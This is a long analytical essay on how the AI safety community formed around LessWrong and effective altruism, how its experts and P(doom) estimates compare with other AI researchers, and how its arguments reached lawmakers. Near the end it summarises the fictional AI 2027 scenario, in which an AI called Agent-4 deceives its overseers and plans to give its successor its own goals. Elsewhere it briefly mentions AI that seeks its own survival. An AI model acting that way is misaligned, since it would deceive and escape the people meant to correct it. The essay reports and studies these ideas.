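The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a political explanation. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve on human nature, cosmists hope to merge with machines and spread through the universe, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

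In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that these movements form one bundle. Each grew out of earlier ones, often through the same people, and they share a vision of immortal "posthumans" living in abundance among the stars. On this view, doomers and accelerationists belong to the same tradition, despite their disagreements. Torres accepts that AI companies want profit, but thinks the bundle explains why they are pursuing AGI in particular.

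Gebru and Torres trace this vision to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, summarizes their paper as arguing that racism, ableism and other attitudes of twentieth-century eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. The historical evidence includes Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. More recent evidence includes an email Bostrom once sent to the Extropians list, claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He has since apologised and repudiated the email, though Torres complains that he did not take back the claim about intelligence. Torres also cites a former effective altruist's report that leaders had tested a scoring system for members that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

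Torres quotes Bostrom as listing, among possible existential risks, the chance that humanity might become less intelligent because clever people have fewer children. The quotation leaves out an important qualification later in the same paper, where Bostrom says evolution is much too slow for this to matter before other developments overtake it.

Torres's greatest fear concerns longtermist arithmetic. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would then be worth

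10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives,

over a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Anyone who took this sum literally could use it to excuse almost any harm to people living today. Here the comparison with Pascal is fair, because a gigantic reward makes up for a minute probability. But the person with a P(doom) of 10% doesn't need this sum, and can reject longtermism entirely without becoming less afraid of AI.

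### Guilt by association

The history of an idea is a poor guide to whether it is true. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem the accelerationists borrowed, was a eugenicist, but the theorem is still correct. The eugenic connection matters more for judging values. If people who rank others by intelligence are deciding what a "beneficial" AI should do, everyone else has good reason to ask whom it will benefit.

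Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. They say engineers can test a system designed for a particular job, but nobody can properly test an undefined "general" system for safety. Many AI safety researchers would agree with much of this, and some want to halt development because of it.

The bundle's boundaries are also unclear. Torres first describes a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone "linked to" more than one. The later definition includes someone who gives to malaria charities through effective altruism and reads LessWrong for its essays on bias, even if they don't want to live forever and never think about AGI.

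People inside the bundle also disagree about policy. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the work that Andreessen calls a moral obligation. Torres would answer that both men still hope for expansion into space, which is probably true, but that shared hope doesn't help predict which laws they will support. Nor does the bundle explain worry outside it, such as Norbert Wiener's in 1960 or that of Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI after a career in mainstream research.

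If the thesis is right, someone who holds one of the seven ideologies should usually hold most of the others, which a survey could easily check. A more cynical version holds that talk of doom is advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Religion News Service quotes the critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna: "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." Some executives do warn of catastrophe while hurrying to build the technology. But a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. If the company regarded fear as its best advertisement, it would presumably do the opposite.

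### A community that produces its own experts

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) start from how people in AI safety come to know things. They describe an epistemic community, meaning a network with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It grew up around effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and they looked at four activities that hold it together:

- web forums and career advice
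- forecasts about AI
- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions

Each activity can support the others. A student reads about AI on a forum, sees a forecast that makes the problem look urgent, takes career advice and writes papers, which other forum members then discuss. Prizes draw in more people and show them which questions funders care about. In 2022, for example, the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of AI risk, but FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed. Offering money to be proved wrong is more typical of science than of religion, although the fund also chose the questions.

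Ahmed and colleagues don't claim that the experts are right. They worry that moral convictions and claims to knowledge have merged, and that members now bring both into companies, universities and policy organisations. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) uses their work to ask "safety for whom?" A community that worries mainly about extinction may consider a model safe even if it discriminates against female job applicants.

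Their study describes one community in depth and leaves out parallel ones, including the AI ethics researchers who criticize it, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. AI safety's critics also share an outlook and favour a particular outlet. The study and Gebru and Torres's paper appeared in the same special issue of First Monday, whose editors argued that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can publish, as Hendrix (2024) notes in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

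Transformer gives more evidence of insularity. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and has put over $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Researchers often live with, date and work beside one another, and many post results on LessWrong without sending them to a journal, partly because the field moves so fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. But specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety keep reinventing existing methods. Another team compares studies of scheming AI with the ape language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into what the apes did.

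### Stricter norms for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes rules that would address part of this problem. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and a good average score is enough, but a safety researcher has to show that a system won't do something even when someone is trying to make it. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable if the other 0.1% includes a catastrophe. It may also behave better during a test than afterwards.

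Navaie therefore wants journals, funders and laboratories to score papers against a code of eight principles, including independent verification. The code would let outsiders see how researchers reached a claim and challenge it. It would not certify any AI as safe. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests could do that for a general-purpose system, and Gebru and Torres make a similar point.

In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. For zero cases out of n, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Navaie uses is

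3.84 / (n + 3.84),

or 27.8% for ten papers. Navaie concludes that independent checking can't be common, but over a quarter of papers would still be a fair number. If the planned study of at least 30 papers also found none, the limit would drop to about 11%.

A more basic weakness of the pilot is that a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself, because other teams can't repeat the work until they have seen it. It would be fairer to look for replications two years after publication, and also to apply the same test to ordinary AI papers, which may do no better.

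The code also has a procedure for deciding when information is too dangerous to publish. LessWrong had no such procedure in 2010, when Yudkowsky decided alone, and angrily, to delete a post. An outside panel might have left the post up, and far fewer people would have heard of it.

### When forecasts fail

Failed forecasts offer one way to tell the explanations apart. When the world didn't end in 1844 as the Millerites expected, their movement split and parts of it collapsed, while other believers found reasons to carry on. Predictions about technology have failed too. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

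People who treat a forecaster as an expert should trust them less after a miss. Suppose members think it equally likely that a forecaster's method is good, and right 80% of the time, or bad, and right 20% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the method is good falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%,

and after a second it falls to about 6%. If trust stays where it was, loyalty explains it better than expertise does.

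The evidence so far is mixed. Yudkowsky gave up his early belief that a smarter mind would be a better one, and religious believers rarely abandon a central doctrine. Yet many members still deferred to him in 2022, despite his failed forecasts. The typical date LessWrong members give for the Singularity has moved decades earlier since 2014, whereas prophets whose predictions fail usually postpone them. This shift is consistent with members responding to improvements in AI, but it would be more convincing if they also moved their dates later after a disappointing year.

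The ideological explanation needs a different test, because it ties beliefs to interests. Researchers could record people's P(doom) before they apply for jobs at AI companies, then ask again a year after some of them have started. If P(doom) fell much more among those who were hired than among those who weren't, their salaries and new colleagues would be the most likely reason.

Sceptics and believers could also write down which results would change their minds, then examine the same experiments together. If the sceptics grew more worried as they learned more, that would favour the expertise explanation. Fisher and Severini give a reason to expect a smaller shift in the sceptics' views. They argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology develops over long periods, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether anything non-biological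 can be intelligent. Someone can know a great deal about neural networks and still have no special authority on the first two questions.

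## Did the forums supply AI safety with its researchers?

Universities offered almost no jobs in AI safety during its early years, so its first researchers had to come from elsewhere. In the usual story, a student enjoys *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a Harry who thinks like a scientist, then moves on to LessWrong and comes across the argument about superintelligence. The student joins an effective altruism group at university, takes advice from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wins a fellowship and gets a job. Some people have taken every one of these steps, but it's hard to say how many.

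### Counting the readers

LessWrong's 2011 survey recorded how its 1,090 respondents found the site. Of these, 302 (27.7%) had been reading since the Overcoming Bias days, 259 (23.8%) came through blogs, 196 (18%) through the Harry Potter story, 121 (11.1%) through friends and 96 (8.8%) through search engines. One person came because of a class in school. The blog that brought in the most readers, Common Sense Atheism, belonged to Luke Muehlhauser, who became head of Yudkowsky's institute that year.

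Many of these readers were at an age when people choose careers. Half were 25 or younger, and 43% were students. About a third were computer scientists, but only 43 people (3.9%) were involved in AI.

But the survey counted readers, not researchers, and a small share of the readers could make up a large share of the researchers. Suppose 10 of the 196 people who came through the Harry Potter story later went into AI safety. They would be only 5% of that group, but a fifth of a field of 50 people.

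Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent AI safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, for their decision to join the field, but it doesn't say how many. Their accounts are good evidence of what influenced them, though some might have found the subject by another route a year or two later.

The company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most were under 30, 84% were male, and only four called themselves conservative. Only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, so most of the others had arrived since early 2022. ChatGPT was released during that period, and people then no longer needed a specialist forum to hear that AI might be dangerous.

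This survey can't show what share of researchers came from LessWrong, because AE Studio recruited nearly all of its respondents there. It does show that working professionals read LessWrong, since the respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they helped to lead an alignment organisation.

Fellowships are now a common way into AI safety research. One of the best known, MATS, pairs early-career people with experienced mentors. Transformer reports that applications have grown about twentyfold in three years and that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. These figures show how many people want to work on AI safety, but not where they first heard of it. Fellowships could easily find out by asking every applicant, then comparing the answers of those they accept and those they reject.

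The forums' influence is easier to see after someone becomes interested in AI safety. Donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of the training. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Researchers who want to join the Alignment Forum must first win the trust of existing members, which they can do by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators say having a job in alignment isn't enough. A newcomer who learned about AI risk from a newspaper therefore still has good reasons to use the forums, and a later survey would find them there.

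### The founders of the AI companies

The forums may have had their largest effect through a few people who started companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told LessWrong readers in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century, with engineered pathogens a close second. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis had met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel's fund was one of DeepMind's first backers.

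Sam Altman made the broadest claim in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

The evidence for Thiel's investment is the most solid of these, because a particular event led to a particular sum of money. Legg's interview shows that he shared the forum's main worry, but he probably didn't get it from LessWrong, since he had worked around 2000 for Ben Goertzel, a regular on the early mailing lists. Altman's tweet is direct but hard to take at face value, because he was needling a critic who wants companies like his to stop, and he had no part in founding DeepMind. His email to Elon Musk in May 2015, made public later in a lawsuit, is better evidence of his thinking at the time. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would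 be good if someone other than Google got there first. The email doesn't mention Yudkowsky or any forum.

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, and found some of them uneasy about these links. Safety was a stated reason for founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't careful enough. Five of the 17 thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist at all. One interviewee, Daniel Filan, compared the situation to people very worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies, and said you might think something was going wrong. Another, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT gave the world some experience of AI and got policymakers interested. If Altman is even partly right, the forums recruited people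 to make AI safe and also helped start the race those people now worry about.

### Why are safety researchers so much more worried?

The February 2026 survey on the EA Forum covered 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. In autumn 2023, published AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question. Their mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

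The two surveys asked different questions. In 2023 researchers gave the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The 2026 question had a deadline, which should lower the answers, but it covered every cause, which should raise them. One summit attendee said most of their probability came from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they didn't consider necessarily bad. AI had also improved a lot in the two years between the surveys. The true gap may be larger or smaller than fivefold, but these differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

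Sceptics have mostly disputed the 5% figure. They suspect that worried researchers were more willing to respond, and that the typical AI researcher is therefore less concerned than the survey suggests. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because many of the questions were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

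AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the survey team's defence. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 answered. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered payment so that people with no strong feelings would also reply. The team randomly assigned each respondent one of several versions of the extinction question, so only 1,321 people answered the one above. The other versions had medians of 5% or 10%. People who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear.

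AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll that suggested perhaps 10% of those who didn't answer had refused because of their opinions, and says this would hardly matter. A short calculation supports this. Ten percent of the non-respondents is about 8.6% of the 20,000 people invited. Suppose all of them would have answered below 5%, and that everyone else who ignored the invitation thinks like those who replied. If x is the share of actual replies below the corrected median, then

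0.086 + 0.914 × x = 0.5, so x ≈ 0.45.

The corrected median is thus the 45th percentile of the actual replies, which AI Impacts says is still 5% on one of its two sets of extinction questions. The median barely moves because so many people gave 5%, a convenient round number. For the same reason, the median isn't a very precise measure of what they believe.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but has described the results only as "coming soon".

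### Better informed or self-selected?

Safety researchers may be more worried than other AI researchers because they know more about the danger, but self-selection alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 AI researchers have a P(doom) of 5% and the other 3,000 have a P(doom) of 25%, so the median is 5%. If 2% of the more worried group and 0.1% of the less worried group move into safety work, the safety field gets 60 people at 25% and 7 at 5%. Its median is 25%, although no one has changed their mind.

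*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strong such selection can be. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, attendees answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range, higher than the safety leaders' median. The organisers name self-selection as one likely reason for the difference, but they had also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have pushed answers up.

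The summit's guests may have been selected even more narrowly. One critic complained on the EA Forum that the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, then gave them memos promoting some of those ideas. An organiser accepted the first point as fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the memos had much less influence than the critic implied.

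The best evidence that information affects concern about AI risk is a survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning, reported in Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The survey measured how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, and the least concerned were the least familiar with them. For example, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Asked how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93.

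This result is easy to over-interpret. One of the four ideas was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which few people encounter outside LessWrong and its offshoots, so the test partly measures exposure to the forums. People who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. Only about 9% of the respondents, roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship. They knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so both groups had gaps in their knowledge.

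The ordinary AI researchers are self-selected too. People who believe advanced AI will probably kill everyone have a good reason not to work on improving it, and those who improve it for a living have an incentive to hope it's harmless. Tech Brew (2025) describes a survey of AI researchers in which those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. By contrast, the summit attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to be slightly more pessimistic.

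Fellowships could help separate the two explanations. MATS turns away many good applicants, so it could ask applicants for their P(doom) when they apply and again a year later, then compare those it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. Even then, a person who changed their mind during a fellowship might have learned something true or merely adopted the opinion of the people around them.

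The two groups may be closer on policy than their probabilities suggest. Roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work at the frontier. Someone with a P(doom) of 5% can easily want the same policy as someone with 25%, since either risk would be enormous by the standards of any other industry.

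### The charge of insularity

Eight of McLean's 17 interviewees named insularity as one of the field's mistakes. The other nine didn't necessarily disagree, because the interviews were loosely structured and the subject didn't come up in all of them. The eight had different complaints. Two thought safety researchers had dismissed AI ethics too quickly, two wanted more contact with universities, two wanted more respect for other disciplines, and two objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", which can make the field sound like a cult.

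Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that the insularity was deliberate. She recalled people in the field complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were joining and that the field was less fun than it used to be. Yudkowsky had wanted to keep "enthusiastic idiots" off a mailing list in 1999, so the attitude at least has a precedent. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, heard a milder explanation when he asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some told him that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

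Several of McLean's interviewees criticised MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, but nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed. Everyone McLean approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the criticism came from inside the field. That makes it more credible, because the interviewees had little to gain from making their own field look bad.

Insularity may have shaped the content of the research as well as how researchers behaved. Nine interviewees thought the field leaned too heavily on abstract arguments like those in Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Alex Turner complained of long chains of reasoning and loose analogies that nobody had tried to test. Four interviewees thought too many people adopted the views of a few leaders, and one of the four, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many defer without realising it.

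AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers suggests that many had not simply adopted what they took to be the common view in their field. Respondents gave their own views, then guessed those of the whole community. They guessed well about which kinds of research their colleagues found promising. But most did not expect AGI within five years and wrongly believed that most of their colleagues did, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to post about it. More than 55% thought alignment should draw on more disciplines, but they expected others to be lukewarm about the idea.

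### Safety and ethics as separate worlds

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which studies harms from existing systems, such as discrimination. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped which of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection had written papers together.

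They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Their other percentages imply that for every collaboration across the divide, there were about 2.8 between safety authors and 2.1 between ethics authors:

(2.8 + 2.1) / (2.8 + 2.1 + 1) = 4.9 / 5.9 ≈ 83%.

If the same authors had paired up at random, about half of the collaborations would have stayed within a camp, so the divide is real. But the calculation uses only two camps, while 51% of the authors had written on both subjects by the study's own measure. Roytburg and Miller either left these people out of the calculation or assigned each of them to a camp. If they left them out, the 83.1% figure excludes the half of the authors most likely to connect the two fields. The "mixed" label is broad, though, since one ethics keyword in one paper is enough for an author to receive it.

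Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this concentration arises because a few scientists have so many co-authors. The number of steps between authors is better evidence that the fields are separated, since 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

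The study provides little evidence about whether the forums caused the split. It leaves out preprints and forum posts, where LessWrong's regulars publish much of their work, and many of its "safety" authors may never have visited the site. The two fields also disagree on substance. Ethics researchers object that worry about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming, while engineers complain that a demand for justice is hard to turn into a specification.

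Some safety researchers think the split is wasteful. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, told McLean that stopping a language model from producing toxic text is a great test of whether anyone can align it. He added that people in both fields want independent audits and more testing before release.

### A question that universities neglected

The forums' defenders can reply that for years nobody else wanted to do the research. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel "about someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Federal funding agencies had, and still have, little interest in the subject. A young researcher who wanted to work on it in the early 2010s could go to Yudkowsky's institute, Bostrom's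 institute at Oxford or DeepMind, but had few other choices. The community was insular partly because others avoided it. This history fits Ahmed and colleagues' description of a community that produces its own experts.

Universities played some part. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016. When language models became powerful enough to experiment on, departments quickly took up safety research, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. Perhaps academics would have taken it up in the 2020s even if LessWrong had never existed. If so, the forums gave the field a head start, and students who arrived after ChatGPT found mentors, donors and a stock of arguments already in place.

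The value of the head start depends on the quality of the early work. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another of McLean's interviewees, thought that purely theoretical projects had not worked well and that the current ones wouldn't either. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that the best work is now empirical, but he defended the theoretical projects, pointing out that nobody had a capable general-purpose model to run experiments on when MIRI was doing its theory.

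## How did forum arguments reach lawmakers?

Arguments from LessWrong usually reach senators indirectly, through a book, a magazine article, a witness at a hearing or a member of staff. The best evidence of this influence is an official quoting a text or saying they have read it. The next best is a personal or financial connection, where someone from the forums' network advises the official, testifies, or pays for the official's staff. Similar language is the weakest evidence, because lawmakers can get the same ideas elsewhere. For example, in June 2025, according to a transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi explained AGI to a committee by playing a film clip, which he introduced as part of *The Matrix*, and describing its villains as a rogue AI army.

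Even documented reading only shows that an argument arrived. An official may read something carefully and then do the opposite.

### From Bostrom's book to a Senate hearing

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the forums' arguments their first large readership. Burden and colleagues describe it as a collection of ideas from at least the previous decade. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits the book with taking the fear of extinction from rationalist blogs to the *New York Times* bestseller list. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation, though by then he had also discussed the subject with people who were building AI.

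The path through Sam Altman is better documented. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted those words to him at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, and added that Altman may have had in mind the effect on jobs. Altman had meant extinction, but Blumenthal quoted him without Bostrom's reasoning and gave the words a more familiar meaning.

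### An article and a sentence

Yudkowsky had made the argument to a general audience himself that March, in TIME. He wrote that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected "every single member of the human species and all biological life on Earth" to die. He wanted a worldwide halt to training large models, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and thought countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban.

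Within a day of the article's publication, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about its prediction that everyone would die. People in the room laughed, and she replied that the administration already had a blueprint for AI policy. The article had more effect on John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore who told the publication Transformer that he had known nothing about AI before he came across it. He now runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction from AI.

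In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| | Yudkowsky's article | The extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Everyone dies | Extinction is a risk |
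| Likelihood | The most likely result | Not given |
| Cause | A far smarter AI that doesn't care about people | Not given |
| Remedy | A worldwide halt, backed by force | A "global priority" |

The omissions made the sentence easy to sign. Someone with a P(doom) of 1% could agree with it, as could someone at 90% or an executive who intended to keep building AI. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also helped, because governments already had departments and treaties for both.

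Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address that September, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Its single sentence proposed no remedy and did not explain how extinction might happen, so politicians could supply their own answers. During the summit the American vice president, Kamala Harris, asked whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman in them. Wang reads this as a challenge to the summit's idea of safety.

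California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, came closer to what the forums meant by safety. It mainly addressed AI that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Wang traces this view of safety to cybernetics and transhumanism, but that alone would show only a similarity of ideas. The forums and the bill were also linked through people, because the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

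### The fellows in Congress

Besides texts, policy fellows were another route. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. The three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, write AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow came directly from OpenAI.

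Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of Yudkowsky's institute, is the strongest personal link to the forums. By 2023 he was Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI policy and one of Anthropic's four directors.

Critics made three complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network would draw Congress's attention away from the bias and misinformation that existing systems produce. She also thought that requiring a licence to build advanced AI, which several people in the network favoured, would protect the biggest companies from competition. Tim Stretton, who studies congressional ethics, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

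Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue any particular policy, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing them. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that licensing would burden rich companies most, because smaller ones weren't building systems dangerous enough to need a licence. Both men pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows.

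The reply about screening needs qualifying, because an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. But the same document welcomed "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. The senators' offices played down the fellows' importance. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, and Senator Martin Heinrich's said senior staff always supervised theirs.

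These links through personnel are well documented, but they don't show that a fellow changed a bill. Senators who already worried about AI had more reason to want a fellow who understood it. Someone could test whether fellows made a difference by comparing the bills and hearing questions of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that asked for one and didn't get one, before and after the placement.

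Politico's best evidence of an effect concerns Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity. That April, Alstott wrote in an email that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and stressed that it was not a RAND report. A RAND spokesman confirmed the email's contents and said that no funder can influence RAND's findings. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney was evidently frightened already, so the testimony may have strengthened his belief rather than created it. Congress has not passed a licensing law.

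### *AI 2027* and the vice president

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best example of a single text that can be traced from the forums into government. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, was a regular on LessWrong, where in 2021 he posted a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026. He later worked at OpenAI and resigned because he didn't trust it to handle AGI responsibly. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable, became known through LessWrong and then his own blog, Slate Star Codex. Thomas Larsen had done research at Yudkowsky's institute and founded a lobbying group in Washington. The other authors were Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard.

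In their scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models early in 2027, which makes American officials unwilling to slow down. By September, hundreds of thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 are improving the company's algorithms about 50 times as fast as its human staff could alone. The staff can no longer follow the work, and they find evidence that Agent-4 has been deceiving them and plans to give its successor goals that serve Agent-4.

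The story then has two endings. In one, the company carries on because China is only months behind, and a later AI kills nearly everyone around 2030 with biological weapons. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, although a small committee ends up with enormous power.

The plot combines two old forum arguments, that machines could design ever better machines and that an AI might behave well only until it no longer had to. It sets both during a race with China, which Washington was already worried about.

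In May 2025 Kokotajlo appeared on Interesting Times, a *New York Times* podcast, where Ross Douthat introduced him as "herald of the apocalypse". Days later Douthat published an interview with Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read Kokotajlo's paper, though he hadn't listened to the episode. Asked about a pause in AI development, Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

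The reading of the scenario is very well documented, but forum members disagreed about what it had achieved. One thought the scenario had mostly failed because people took it as a warning about China. Another thought it was an immense success that a vice president had not immediately dismissed a pause in AI development.

The administration's later actions support the pessimist's view. Three months before his interview with Douthat, Vance had said in Paris that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In July the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A reader who accepts the scenario's dates and its picture of China close behind can easily conclude that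 America should hurry.

Gary Marcus made a harsher version of this criticism in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that many of the scenario's talking points had resonated in Washington, and that it was practically marketing material for companies that wanted investors to think AGI was imminent. He also reported that Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI this decade. Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate again. By November 2026, he thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 was more likely than not.

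Kokotajlo's follow-up, "AI 2040: Plan A", is more directly relevant to Vance's question. In that scenario, which Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, the United States and China become far more open with each other about their AI research, so that neither has to race out of fear of what the other is hiding.

### What members of Congress said they had heard

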